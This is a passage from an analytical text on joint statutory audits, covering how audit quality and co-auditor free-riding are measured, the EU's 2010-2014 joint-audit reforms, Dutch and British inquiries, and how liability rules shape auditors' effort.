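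A clean report can also be right by luck. *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, describes an auditor who does almost no work and signs a standard report. Serious errors are rare at listed companies, so this auditor will usually be right, and the report will look the same as one from a firm that checked everything. A joint auditor that leaves the work to its partner is just as hard to spot. Researchers therefore have to infer quality from things that careful auditing should affect, but all of these have other causes too.

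### How to calculate abnormal accruals

Accruals are a company's profit minus its cash flow. The two rarely match in a given year. For example, a sale on credit adds to profit before the customer pays, and depreciation lowers profit without using cash. A manager who inflates profit on paper brings in no extra cash, so accruals rise. Researchers look for accruals larger than the company's business would explain.

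Many of them use the modified Jones model, which predicts normal accruals as a share of the company's assets at the start of the year, *A*:

normal accruals / *A* = *a* / *A* + *b* × (change in revenue − change in receivables) / *A* + *c* × equipment / *A*

The model subtracts receivables, the money that customers owe, because managers can inflate revenue with doubtful credit sales. Equipment, which here includes property and plant, is a proxy for depreciation, so *c* is normally negative. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* by regression, either from the company's other years or from similar companies in the same year. Abnormal accruals are the actual accruals minus the prediction.

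Take a retailer with assets of €1,000 million, a profit of €60 million and a cash flow of €70 million. Its accruals are −€10 million, or −1.0 percent of assets. Revenue rose by €100 million and receivables by €40 million, and the company owns equipment worth €500 million. If the regression gives *a* = 5, *b* = 0.10 and *c* = −0.08, the prediction is

0.005 + 0.10 × 0.06 − 0.08 × 0.50 = −0.029, or −2.9 percent of assets.

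Abnormal accruals are therefore 1.9 percent of assets, or €19 million. The managers may have overstated the stock in the warehouse by €19 million, in which case the true profit was €41 million. Or the retailer may have paid €19 million in December for stock for shops opening in spring. Buying stock uses cash without lowering profit, so without that purchase, cash flow would have been €89 million and accruals would have been as predicted. The model gives the same result in both cases, so someone has to count the stock to tell them apart.

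The model is known to handle growth of this kind poorly. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh (2017), in *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices*, show that common versions, when applied to quarterly data, do not adequately allow for the accruals that growth naturally produces. Owens, Zimmerman and Wu (2016), in *Idiosyncratic Shocks to Firm Underlying Economics and Abnormal Accruals*, report that shocks that hit only one company are widespread, affect its accounts for several years and make the models fit worse. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, note that accruals may look inflated merely because a company is very profitable, and give newly listed companies as an example. They recommend different versions of the model depending on how the companies under suspicion are chosen.

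The modified Jones model also signals manipulation too often. *Earnings management*, a textbook chapter, repeats a well-known test on 1,000 companies, using one randomly chosen year for each. A sound test at the 5 percent level would find unusually high accruals in about 5 percent of those years and unusually low ones in another 5 percent. The model found them in 8.2 and 9.0 percent, possibly because the usual calculation understates how uncertain the prediction is.

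Abnormal accruals are only weakly linked to the auditor's work. A free-riding auditor would let more inflated profits through, which should raise abnormal accruals at companies whose managers try to inflate profits. But *Accruals and long term nonfinancial assets* (Poretti, 2024) cites evidence that the faults inspectors find in audits are more closely related to total accruals than to abnormal accruals. The calculation meant to isolate manipulation may therefore discard useful information about the audit.

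### Restatements, inspections and warnings

A company restates its accounts when it corrects figures it has already published. Free-riding should lead to more restatements, but only if somebody later finds the errors. Suppose that single auditors miss 50 of 100 errors and free-riding pairs miss 64. If 40 percent of the errors missed by single auditors and 31 percent of those missed by pairs are later found, both lead to about 20 restatements. A lower discovery rate for pairs is plausible in France, where one joint auditor often stays when the other leaves and has little reason to reopen accounts that it signed.

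Enforcement cases have a similar problem. Dechow (2011) warns that the US Securities and Exchange Commission may be more likely to pursue companies whose share price falls sharply after the manipulation becomes public, because investors' losses are then easier to identify.

Doxey and colleagues nevertheless favour restatements as a measure, and conclude from the rarity of serious restatements since 2007 that American audits are very good. They argue that the risk of an undetected error, though unknown for any one audit, can be estimated for a whole market, but this works only if most serious errors eventually surface. The head of the US audit regulator called a 46 percent rate of deficiencies in inspected audits unacceptably high. A high deficiency rate is compatible with few restatements, because inspectors can fault an auditor for gathering too little evidence even when the accounts are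 correct.

Inspections are therefore the better guide to free-riding, which should show up as sparse audit files and missing cross-reviews. However, inspectors tend to select riskier audits, and joint auditors have more duties to breach than a single firm. Inspectors can also miss free-riding when a firm that relied on its co-auditor keeps its files in order.

Going-concern warnings, unlike accruals, are the auditor's own decision. An auditor who has barely looked at a company's finances may miss the danger and give no warning, or may warn to be safe because that takes less work than a proper investigation. Free-riding could therefore raise or lower the number of warnings. Warnings also depend on the partner in charge. In a study of 136 Belgian audit partners, summarised by the American Accounting Association, partners with a more sceptical temperament were more likely to give one. The study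 covered 19,200 yearly observations of companies in financial distress, about 26 percent of which received a warning.

Free-riding should also let more companies reach a profit target by adjusting their figures. But managers can reach the target by changing the business instead, for example by offering distributors a discount for ordering early. In 1993, the contact lens division of Bausch & Lomb shipped large quantities to distributors less than two weeks before the end of the financial year. Some employees had given distributors an unauthorised right to return the lenses, so the company should not have counted these shipments as sales. If the distributors had really bought the lenses, even a diligent auditor might have had nothing to correct.

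Lenders should charge less if they trust a company's accounts, so free-riding would raise the interest rate only if lenders noticed or suspected it. Rates also depend on the company's debts, its collateral and the state of the economy.

### What a higher fee pays for

Free-riding should lower the cost of an audit, because the firms work fewer hours, but it does not necessarily lower the fee. The table shows four ways that the fee for a joint audit can be 30 percent higher than the fee for a single audit.

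| Audit | Hours | Basis of the fee | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single firm | 1,000 | €150 an hour | €150,000 |
| Joint, with more checking | 1,300, of which 300 on new tests | €150 an hour | €195,000 |
| Joint, with duplicated work | 1,300, of which 300 on repeated work | €150 an hour | €195,000 |
| Joint, with market power | 1,000 | €195 an hour | €195,000 |
| Joint, with free-riding | 800 | €150 an hour, plus €75,000 for shared liability | €195,000 |

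French rules make some duplication unavoidable. According to a list of tasks in Dijkgraaf and colleagues, each firm has to assess the risks separately and compare the main figures with its own expectations.

Joint audits can increase audit firms' market power because each company needs two firms. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues note that large companies often avoid their main competitors' auditors. If a company needs a large network and its rival already uses two of the five, it has three to choose from. It may also want to keep one of those three free for consulting work that its auditors aren't allowed to do.

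Biswas and colleagues interpret higher fees as payment for extra effort, whereas Lesage and colleagues conclude that better quality cannot explain them. The first interpretation depends on audit risk and warnings, and the second on abnormal accruals, so fees add little independent evidence.

### Careful companies and second auditors

The most favourable results for joint audit come from Sweden, where companies could choose it. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012) studied listed and private companies separately in *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* Besides the lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings already mentioned, they found that companies with joint auditors reported profits more cautiously, seemed less likely to become insolvent within a year and paid substantially higher fees.

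Companies with two auditors could have fewer errors in their accounts even if the second auditor caught none. Suppose 100 careful companies have serious errors in 4 percent of their accounts and 100 careless ones in 12 percent. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones choose joint audits, the error rate is 5.6 percent among companies with two auditors and 8.8 percent among the rest. The whole difference arises because careful companies chose joint audits more often, a problem known as self-selection.

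The results held when Zerni and colleagues matched companies with joint auditors to similar ones with a single Big 4 auditor, but it is hard to match companies on how careful they are. The results on insolvency are a reason for suspicion, because a second auditor can do little to make a company more solvent, even if it makes the accounts more reliable. Lenders may have been more confident in the figures, but sounder companies may also have been more willing to pay for two auditors. Some of the academics whom Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted similarly suggested that a good company might buy a joint audit to advertise its quality.

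Selection could also work the other way. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, Swedish companies with strong minority shareholders were more likely to have joint auditors, and the law lets a large enough minority ask for a second auditor. Shareholders who distrust the managers have the most reason to ask. In that case joint audits would be more common at troubled companies, and a simple comparison would understate their benefit. Selection may also explain why another study, of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, found lower fees at companies that chose joint audits.

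### Small samples and reviews of the research

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Suppose that 5 percent of companies try to inflate profits by 5 percent of assets, and that one kind of audit misses half of these attempts while another misses 57.5 percent, the figures for a single big firm and a mixed pair in the earlier example. Average abnormal accruals then differ by

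0.05 × 5 × 0.075 ≈ 0.019 percent of assets.

If the standard deviation of abnormal accruals across companies is 8 percent of assets, a study needs nearly three million companies of each kind to have 80 percent power. If better controls halved the standard deviation, it would still need about 700,000 of each. *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting*, one of the largest studies of joint audit, has 4,400 yearly observations.

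A study of auditors' warnings needs fewer companies, but small countries have few such warnings to study. If free-riding reduced the share of distressed companies that receive a warning from 26 to 20 percent, a study would need about 770 distressed companies in each group to detect the change, but Denmark had fewer than 200 listed companies in total.

Low power also distorts reviews of the research. Velte gathered 21 published studies, 11 of them on quality, and counted the significant results in each direction without regard to the size of the effects. There were too few studies for a meta-analysis, which would have combined the estimates. If joint audit did improve quality but each of 11 independent studies had only 20 percent power, about two would show a significant improvement. The chance that a majority would show one is only about 1 percent.

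Dijkgraaf and colleagues gave more weight to studies in higher-ranked journals when findings conflicted, but a journal's rank is a poor guide to how small an effect its studies can detect. All but two of the studies they reviewed showed no effect on quality. The exceptions were the Swedish study and one of just 32 Egyptian companies. An earlier review by the same institute had found more favourable results, but many of those came from studies of two people checking the work within one firm.

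Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, suggest another reason for mixed findings. A rule on joint audits changes both how hard auditors work and which audit firms survive, and each affects the other. Free-riding could lower quality while stronger competition raised it, so a study of the total effect would show little change.

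### An experiment on scepticism

An experiment avoids self-selection because the researcher decides who works under which conditions. *Who's Watching?* (Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander, 2019) reports the Dutch experiment described earlier, in which 47 senior auditors and partners judged whether a company could stay in business. Those who expected a joint auditor's review were less sceptical than those who expected an internal review or none.

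Fourteen participants failed a check on whether they had understood the set-up. Among the other 33, the average rating was 3.14 with a joint auditor, 2.11 with no review and 1.23 with an internal review, where a higher number means less scepticism. The differences were statistically significant whether or not the 14 were included.

This is some of the most direct evidence on how auditors respond to a second firm, but its clearest finding is that a colleague's review makes auditors more sceptical. The internal-review group differed significantly from the other two, while the evidence that a joint auditor makes auditors less sceptical than no review at all is much weaker. In a real joint audit, each firm would also normally review its own staff's work, so the second firm would add to the internal review rather than replace it.

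All the participants came from one Big 4 firm, and the Big 4 generally opposed joint audits, which may have influenced their answers. They judged a single case on paper, without a real partner or client. The explanation that joint auditors feel less accountable is also uncertain, because the three groups reported similarly high accountability to their own firm and to others such as investors. The groups did not differ significantly in the hours they said they would charge, but some participants found that question badly worded.

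More scepticism is not always better, since an unnecessary warning can frighten off a sound company's lenders. A study of Austrian and German auditors found that those who used a joint approach agreed more often and were more accurate. Accuracy is the more useful test, because two auditors who confer will tend to agree even when both are wrong. However, Forvis Mazars, which hosts the study on its website, profits from joint audits.

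### Data that would measure free-riding

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues called for access to audit files and records of hours. The most useful records would list hours by firm, task and seniority, so researchers could compare how long the same firm spends on similar stock checks when it works alone and when it works with another firm. Fewer hours could reflect a sensible division of labour, so researchers would also need to know what the auditors found.

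Records of cross-reviews would help with that. French auditors already have to document these reviews, and a regulator could count how often one firm's review led the other to do more tests or correct a conclusion. A low count could mean either that the reviewed firm worked well or that the reviewer barely read the file.

Planting known faults in a realistic set of practice accounts would remove the ambiguity. Researchers could randomly assign firms to work alone or in pairs, and have both firms in a pair check the same items. If a firm working alone finds half the faults, two firms that work just as hard and make independent errors should find 75 percent together. Suppose they find only 60 percent. If each firm now finds 37 percent, they are putting in less effort. If each still finds 50 percent, they are working as hard as before but finding many of the same faults.

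To study a joint audit on the French model, researchers would plant faults in the part that one firm tests and the other reviews. They would record whether the tester found each fault and, if not, whether the reviewer did. This would reveal whether the tester becomes careless because a review will follow, and whether the reviewer trusts the tester too much.

About 225 planted faults in each group would give 80 percent power to detect a fall from 50 to 37 percent, if each fault were an independent test. Faults in the same file are not fully independent, so the experiment would need more, but still far fewer than the millions of companies that a study of accruals would require. Auditors who suspect a test will probably work harder, as Bunn warned about guards, so the experiment would tend to understate free-riding in ordinary audits.

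## The European Union's proposal for joint audits, 2010 to 2014

European legislators had no measurements of free-riding when they considered joint audits for the whole European Union. On 13 October 2010 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a Green Paper, a document that invites comments on possible legislation. Many banks had received clean audit reports not long before they revealed huge losses in the financial crisis. The Commission also feared that the collapse of one of the Big 4 would disrupt the whole audit market. It suggested making large companies appoint a consortium of audit firms, with at least one from outside the largest networks, and set out the idea again in its *Impact Assessment* (2011).

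### Competition against quality

The Commission wanted better audits and more competition between audit firms, but these aims call for different rules. If companies may choose any two firms, they can choose both from the Big 4. According to the European Commission, this happened in about a third of the audits of CAC 40 companies in France. Such a pair does nothing for smaller firms and occupies two of the few big ones. A rule that one auditor must be a smaller firm guarantees smaller firms work, but in Deng and colleagues' model a mixed pair produces a worse audit than one big firm.

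In the worked example of that model, the conflict grows with the small firm's role. If the small firm bears half the loss rather than 30 percent, the share of all faults that it finds rises from 7.5 to 12.5 percent, but the big firm makes less effort and its share falls from 35 to 25 percent, so the total drops from 42.5 to 37.5 percent. A small firm can't learn to audit a multinational without doing a substantial part of the work, but in this example, giving it more responsibility makes the pair miss more faults until experience lowers the small firm's costs.

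The Commission's staff thought that one rule could serve both aims. They worried that two Big 4 firms would trust each other's reputation and review each other's work lightly. They thought that pairing a Big 4 firm with a smaller one would lead to more argument and so a better audit. But they also listed as a drawback the danger that the smaller firm would act as a "sub-auditor" and follow the big firm's instructions. They cited the same 2009 work by Fremeaux and Noël for both possibilities, and had no data on which was more common.

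Others treated audit quality and market concentration as separate aims. The Commission reported that a committee of the British House of Lords was not entirely convinced that joint audits would produce better accounts. The committee thought that if the purpose was to reduce concentration, at least one auditor should come from outside the Big 4. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues warned that smaller firms would sometimes lack the resources to audit a large, widely spread company. Including a smaller firm could then help competition but make an improvement in quality less likely.

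### Who argued what

The Commission received almost 700 responses to the Green Paper and outlined them in its *Summary of Responses* (2011). The Big 4 objected that mandatory joint audits would harm quality and cause coordination problems, and that smaller firms with a guaranteed share of the market might have less incentive to grow. Lesage and colleagues instead describe a dispute between Big 4 firms that warned of unbearable costs and smaller firms that promised better quality.

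According to the Commission's summary, the smaller firms relied at least as much on arguments about competition. They pointed to France's less concentrated audit market, and one said it had won joint audits in France, Denmark, Cyprus and Belgium where it would have had little chance of being appointed sole auditor. They also noted that 16 of Denmark's 64 largest public companies, a quarter, had kept joint audits by choice. However, only about a tenth of all Danish listed companies had more than one auditor in 2009.

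Investors were divided. Many feared higher costs and unclear responsibility, or saw no benefit. Others had no objection as long as each company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, made the two audit firms challenge each other. Some companies thought managers would find it harder to collude with two auditors, as French legislators had hoped in 1966. But most companies thought the drawbacks were greater, including overlapping work and costs 15 to 20 percent higher than for an ordinary audit.

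The committees of Europe's securities and insurance supervisors, CESR and CEIOPS, opposed using joint audits to reduce concentration. They expected that when a big firm was paired with a smaller one, the big firm would do the work, because only it had the network and staff to examine a whole international group. This was a forecast rather than a finding, but it came from public bodies that did not sell audits.

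The *Summary* does not tally responses, but a separate *Analysis of the EU Consultation on the Green Paper* (2011) found that most respondents, including public authorities, opposed the Commission's proposed actions. Such a tally is a poor guide to whether joint audit works, because it depends on who chose to respond, and audit firms had the most money at stake.

Lesage and colleagues tried to test the firms' motives by reasoning that if joint audit had no effect on costs or quality, neither side's argument could rest on the public interest. Their early Danish results showed neither effect, so they concluded that both sides were mainly defending their own income. Results from a small market are too weak to support that conclusion, and the higher fees in the published version of the study support the Big 4's warning about cost. A firm's argument can also be correct even when it serves the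 firm's interests. The analysis is still a good reason to discount what either side said about quality, because each took the position that suited its business.

### From a requirement to an incentive

In September 2011 the European Parliament asked for a wide-ranging impact assessment, according to *Audit policy*, a record in Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work. The Commission published its assessment in November, together with a draft regulation. Its staff had scored several options with plus and minus signs. Requiring joint audits for all large public-interest entities and encouraging them through a voluntary scheme with incentives received the same score on every aim, including one plus for widening the choice of auditors. The two options differed only on cost-effectiveness, where the voluntary scheme received two pluses and the requirement received a mixed score.

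The voluntary scheme could widen choice as much as a requirement only if many companies joined, and there was little reason to expect that. Most companies that responded had said the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and most Danish companies had dropped their second auditor when the law let them.

The staff acknowledged that the evidence on cost was thin. They estimated that joint audits would add 5 to 10 percent to fees if both firms charged the same rates. Danish representatives and others told them that the true figure was significantly higher, but gave no estimate. The staff concluded that the data were too poor to justify a requirement. Yet in an annex they wrote that they expected the long-term benefits to exceed the costs, although the evidence on benefits was no better. They called the voluntary use of joint audits by some Austrian and Swedish companies and banks "a clear indicator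 of its value added to audit quality". Such use shows that some companies wanted a second auditor, perhaps to reassure investors, but it doesn't show that the second auditor found more errors.

The draft used rotation, the rule that a company must change its audit firm after a certain number of years, to encourage joint audits. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) would have let a single auditor stay for six years and joint auditors for nine. Neither joint auditor had to be a smaller firm, so the draft dropped the Green Paper's plan to guarantee smaller firms a place. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee suggested 25 years instead. With a limit that long, few companies would appoint a second auditor just to postpone a change.

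The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then negotiated a compromise. According to Parltrack, the Parliament adopted it by 332 votes to 253, with 26 abstentions. The final text, *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), sets much longer time limits than the draft.

| Stage | Limit for a single auditor | Limit with joint auditors | Smaller firm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
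| Green Paper, October 2010 | Length left open | Joint audit compulsory for large companies | Yes |
| Commission's draft, November 2011 | 6 years, exceptionally 8 | 9 years, exceptionally 12 | No |
| Regulation, April 2014 | 10 years, or 20 after a public tender | 24 years | No |

The 20-year and 24-year limits apply only where a member state allows them. To use the 24-year limit, a company must have more than one auditor after the first ten years, and the auditors must present a joint report. In exceptional cases, a national authority can extend either limit by up to two years. The regulation also lets any member state require more than one auditor, so France could keep its system and other countries could copy it.

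In the preamble, the legislators wrote that appointing more than one auditor "would reinforce the professional scepticism and help to increase audit quality". This was more certain than the research justified. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues had reviewed it the year before and found only limited support for any gain in quality. Although the preamble stated the benefit as fact, the legislators did not impose the cost of a second auditor on any company.

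### A weak incentive and a weak test

The draft would have let a company keep its auditor for six years, or nine if it appointed a second one. Under the final law, a company can keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it invites competing bids, or 24 if it appoints a second auditor. Suppose a company pays €10 million a year for its audit and wants to keep the same firm after ten years. If a joint audit adds 5 to 10 percent, the second auditor will cost €7 million to €14 million over the next 14 years. The Commission's staff estimated that running a tender takes a large company up to 1,000 working days, which would cost about €1 million at €1,000 a day. A company that appoints a second auditor normally has to run a selection procedure for that firm as well. For most companies, a tender is therefore the cheaper way to keep an auditor, unless their country offers only the joint option.

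The incentive also works by relaxing another safeguard, rotation, which is meant to stop auditors from becoming too familiar with a client. Joint auditors may keep the same client for longer, and they may work with each other for up to 14 years, or more if the company appoints them together from the start. In the earlier model of repeated visits, supervisors found it easier to stop checking each other when they valued their future work together, and a long joint appointment gives auditors more future work together.

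*EU Statutory AuditReform* (Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, found that the share of public-interest entities with a joint audit rose slightly in countries that allowed the extension and did not rise in the others. Among financial companies, the share almost doubled, but only in countries that allowed the extension. This suggests that the incentive had some effect, particularly on banks and insurers. But countries chose whether to allow the extension, and those where joint audits were already more popular may have been more likely to do so. The increase among financial companies would also be small in absolute terms if few of them had joint auditors before.

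The study's market data run from 2013 to 2017, but the new rules had applied only since June 2016, and transitional periods postponed the first compulsory changes of auditor for many companies. Market concentration across the EU stayed fairly constant, although firms outside the Big 4 gained some market share. Willekens and colleagues could not tell whether audits had improved.

The Commission's staff had presented voluntary joint audit as a way to test the idea before imposing it. However, letting companies choose creates the same self-selection problem that weakened the Swedish and Danish studies. The EU could have learned more by requiring joint audits for a random sample of large companies for some years and recording both audit firms' hours and the results of their cross-reviews. Without such a trial, the next governments to consider joint audit had to rely on much the same evidence.

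### The Dutch and British inquiries

Dijkgraaf and colleagues recount that the Dutch financial markets authority, AFM, considered joint audit in 2018. It thought that a second firm could reduce some failures of the audit market but might introduce new ones, and it could not say that quality would certainly improve. It suggested studying two milder versions. The first would apply only to listed multinationals. In the second, one firm would do the whole audit and another would review it before the auditor signed.

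In January 2020 a Dutch government committee concluded that the effects of a joint audit requirement were too unclear to justify one, and recommended more research. The finance ministry then commissioned the review by Dijkgraaf and colleagues. When it appeared in October 2021, France was still the only European country that required listed companies to have two audit firms.

The British competition authority, the CMA, reached the opposite conclusion in 2019. It recommended mandatory joint audits for most large companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big 4, much as the Green Paper had proposed. It expected smaller firms to build capacity by auditing parts of large companies, and quality to improve in the long term. It cited France as proof that joint audits could reduce concentration without significant harm to quality, although one firm, Mazars, accounts for much of France's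 lower concentration. Critics replied that the CMA's case was theoretical and that there was substantial evidence of higher fees.

The CMA and the Dutch committee had much the same studies available. The CMA took the lack of a measured difference in quality as a sign that joint audit was safe, while the Dutch committee took uncertainty about its effects as a reason not to act. The studies were too imprecise to show which was right, since they could not rule out a modest gain or loss in quality. The choice therefore depended on which side had to prove its case and how much risk a government would accept for more competition.

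After consulting, the British government replaced the CMA's plan with "managed shared audits", which paired a lead firm with a smaller challenger. The scheme was meant to increase competition without relying on two firms to check the same accounts. The British audit regulator predicted that it would let smaller firms grow until they could audit large companies alone.

The government's wider audit reform began in 2018, when the construction and services company Carillion collapsed. City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* reports that ministers shelved the planned bill in November 2023 and that the Labour government revived it after taking power. In July 2025 the government postponed the draft bill because Parliament had too much other legislation, according to the law firm Linklaters' briefing *ARGA delayed again*. By September it had also dropped the idea of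 forcing companies to share their audits, according to a minister's letter cited in Mondaq's *Update on the Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill*.

The government abandoned the whole bill on 20 January 2026, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). ICAEW reports that the minister, Blair McDougall, told a parliamentary committee that growth and less administration for companies took priority. In late 2026 a large British company can therefore still appoint a single firm to audit the whole group, whether or not that firm is in the Big 4.

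## Who pays when two gatekeepers both miss a fault

A law that requires joint audits sets how many firms check a company's accounts. If they all miss an error, liability law determines what each firm pays, and so how much each gains by looking harder. Liability law matters most for gatekeepers, the monitors whose approval other people need or rely on before they buy, fund or release something. An investor who bought shares because two auditors had approved the accounts may sue both auditors and the managers who prepared the accounts.

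### Ways to divide the bill

Under joint and several liability, the investor can collect the whole loss from any one defendant the court holds responsible. A defendant who pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others, a claim lawyers call contribution. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability* gives an example in which A, B and C are responsible for 40, 35 and 25 percent. On a loss of 100, A may have to pay everything and then recover 35 from B and 25 from C. If B has no money, A bears 75.

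Under proportionate liability, A still owes only 40 if B cannot pay, and the investor loses B's 35. The choice between the rules is therefore largely about who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. A cap is simpler and limits what a defendant can owe, however large the loss or the defendant's share of the blame.

If both monitors in the earlier example can pay and they split the loss equally, the two rules have the same effect, and together the monitors find 36 percent of faults, as before. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, reach the same conclusion for two solvent firms that dump waste in one landfill under strict liability, where firms pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Each firm dumps too much under either rule because the other pays for part of the extra damage. Charging each firm for all the extra damage it causes would fix this, but the payments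 would no longer add up to the total damage, as Holmstrom's theorem implies.

Joint and several liability and proportionate liability can lead to different payments even when both defendants are solvent, if a court might hold only one of them responsible. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a claim of 100 with an even chance of success against each of two defendants. If the two outcomes are independent, the plaintiff has a 75 percent chance of winning against at least one defendant. Each defendant then expects to pay 37.5 under joint and several liability and 25 under proportionate liability. If the plaintiff can only win against both or lose against both, each expects to pay 25 under either rule.

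### When one monitor cannot pay

If one monitor has no money, it has nothing to lose and makes no effort. Under joint and several liability, the solvent monitor then faces the whole loss and chooses an effort of 0.5, just as it would alone. Under proportionate liability, it faces a loss of only 50 and chooses 0.25.

| Who can pay, and the rule | Effort of each | Faults found | Loss plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
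| Both, under either rule | 0.20 and 0.20 | 36% | 72 |
| Both, with a cap of 30 each | 0.13 and 0.13 | 24% | 79 |
| One, joint and several | 0.50 and 0 | 50% | 75 |
| One, joint and several with a cap of 60 | 0.30 and 0 | 30% | 79 |
| One, proportionate | 0.25 and 0 | 25% | 81 |

The solvent monitor finds more faults when its partner has no money than two solvent monitors find together, because the partner cannot share the damages. The result is less extreme if the partner can pay 20. The two then find 41 percent of faults under joint and several liability and 29 percent under proportionate liability.

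The solvent monitor will want a higher fee for this. Its effort and expected payments total 75 with a penniless partner under joint and several liability, compared with 36 with a solvent one. A large audit firm therefore has a financial reason to object to a small co-auditor, even if it has no doubts about the small firm's work.

Joint and several liability can also backfire. A firm that expects to lose everything it owns has nothing more to lose, so it may behave as if it were insolvent too. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect and find that it occurs over a wider range of cases under joint and several liability, because the firm owes more under that rule.

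The effect appears in the example once the monitor has two clients. Suppose each client's accounts contain a fault worth 100, the monitor's partner on both jobs has no money, and the monitor has 100. Under joint and several liability, missing one fault costs the monitor everything, so checking saves it money only if it finds both. That isn't worth the effort, so it doesn't check either client. Under proportionate liability, each miss costs it 50, and it checks both clients with a thoroughness of 0.25. If the monitor had 200, joint and several liability would again lead it to choose 0.5 for each client. The two rules produce equal effort when it has about 133.

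### Paying only for carelessness

Most countries hold auditors liable for negligence, so an auditor pays only if its work fell below a standard of care. Suppose a court can see how thorough each monitor was and sets the standard at one third, the efficient level when both check the same thing. Meeting the standard costs a monitor 100 × (1/3)², or about 11. If only one monitor falls short, and it must pay the full 100 for a missed fault, its effort and expected damages total at least 56. If it must pay only half, they still total at least 31. Both monitors therefore do best by meeting the standard, and together they find 56 percent of faults. This avoids Holmstrom's result because the penalty depends on each monitor's own effort.

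The rule for dividing damages matters more if a negligent monitor pays only for the extra loss that its carelessness caused, as Kornhauser and Revesz assume in their main argument. If one monitor finds only one sixth of faults while its partner meets the standard, the expected loss rises from 44 to 56, an increase of about 11 before rounding. Under joint and several liability, the negligent monitor pays for the whole increase and spends 3 on effort. Its total of 14 exceeds the 11 it would cost to meet the standard. Under proportionate liability, it pays for only half the increase, so its total falls to about 8. The investor bears the other half because the careful partner owes nothing. In equilibrium, one monitor meets the standard, the other finds one sixth of faults, and together they find 44 percent.

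If both monitors were careless under joint and several liability and each paid half of the extra loss, each would choose 0.2, at a cost of about 14 in effort and damages. Either could cut its own cost to 11 by meeting the standard, so the arrangement would not last. Kornhauser and Revesz prove more generally that, with a standard set at the socially best level and solvent defendants, the only equilibrium is for both to comply. Their earlier paper, *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), also examined standards set at the wrong level and rules that allow no contribution claims. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) had already applied economic analysis to the same area of law.

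When lawsuits are expensive, no investor would pay for one he was sure to lose, as Ewert (2006) points out in *Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors' Liability Regimes*, a report for the European Commission by the consultancy London Economics. If everyone knew that auditors always met a precise standard, nobody would sue, and auditors would have no legal reason to keep meeting it. In equilibrium, auditors must sometimes fall short, often enough to make lawsuits worthwhile.

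### When courts misjudge the work

Real auditing standards leave much to professional judgement, so an auditor cannot be certain how a court will assess its work. How this uncertainty affects the auditor's effort depends on the size of the court's errors.

If the standard is again one third, assume that a negligent monitor pays the full loss, or half if the court holds both negligent. The court estimates each monitor's thoroughness separately, and each estimate may be off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. A monitor exactly at the standard then has an even chance of being held negligent, while one at 43 percent is safe. Both choose 43 percent and together find 68 percent of faults. This is slightly too much checking, since effort and losses total 70 rather than the lowest possible 67.

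Now suppose the court is much less reliable. A monitor at the standard still has an even chance of losing, but 10 more points of thoroughness lower that chance by only 5 points. Extra care now gives little protection, so each monitor chooses a thoroughness of 25 percent, and together they find 44 percent of faults. Small court errors can therefore make monitors overcautious, while large ones weaken the incentive to take care. Ewert emphasises the favourable case, in which auditors may work harder under a vague standard than under strict liability because extra effort makes both a missed error and a finding of negligence less likely.

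A stricter standard can also lower effort. In the model of *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, raising the required quality leads some of the less skilled auditors to do worse work. Suppose the small firm from the earlier example, which pays 200*p*² for its checking, has a partner that always complies. The small firm will meet a standard of 40 percent. If the standard rises to 50 percent, complying would cost it 50, while checking with a thoroughness of only 12.5 percent and risking the damages would cost it 47 on average. It therefore checks less, and the share of faults that the pair finds falls from 64 to 56 percent.

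### When less liability produces more effort

In most lawsuits over bad accounts, the auditor's co-defendant is the company or its managers, who are often bankrupt by then, rather than a second auditor. Economists have mainly modelled this situation. Narayanan (1994), in *An Analysis of Auditor Liability Rules*, was one of several economists who compared strict liability with negligence, and joint and several with proportionate liability, when outsiders cannot fully observe the auditor's effort.

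Proportionate liability can increase effort if the auditor's share of the blame depends on how hard it worked. Suppose an auditor works alongside a bankrupt company. Under joint and several liability, the auditor faces the full loss of 100 and chooses a thoroughness of 50 percent. With a fixed share of one half, it chooses 25 percent. If its share is instead 100 percent up to a thoroughness of 25 percent, then falls by two percentage points for each additional point of thoroughness, it chooses 58 percent, because each extra check lowers both the chance of a missed fault and its share of the bill.

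Patterson and Wright (2003), in *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes*, found that proportionate liability with a large reduction for extra effort lowered audit risk when the auditor chose only how hard to look and any evidence of fraud was conclusive. The result did not hold when the evidence was inconclusive and the auditor also had to judge it. A plausible reason is that an auditor who will pay less for a mistake has less to fear from accepting doubtful figures.

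Investors may also sue less often when an auditor will pay only part of the loss, which gives auditors less reason to fear a lawsuit. Chan and Pae (1998), in *An Analysis of the Economic Consequences of the Proportionate Liability Rule*, showed that audit effort, lawsuits and audit fees can all fall as a result. They also showed that society can still be better off, because audits and lawsuits cost money and investors pay for generous damages in advance through higher audit fees.

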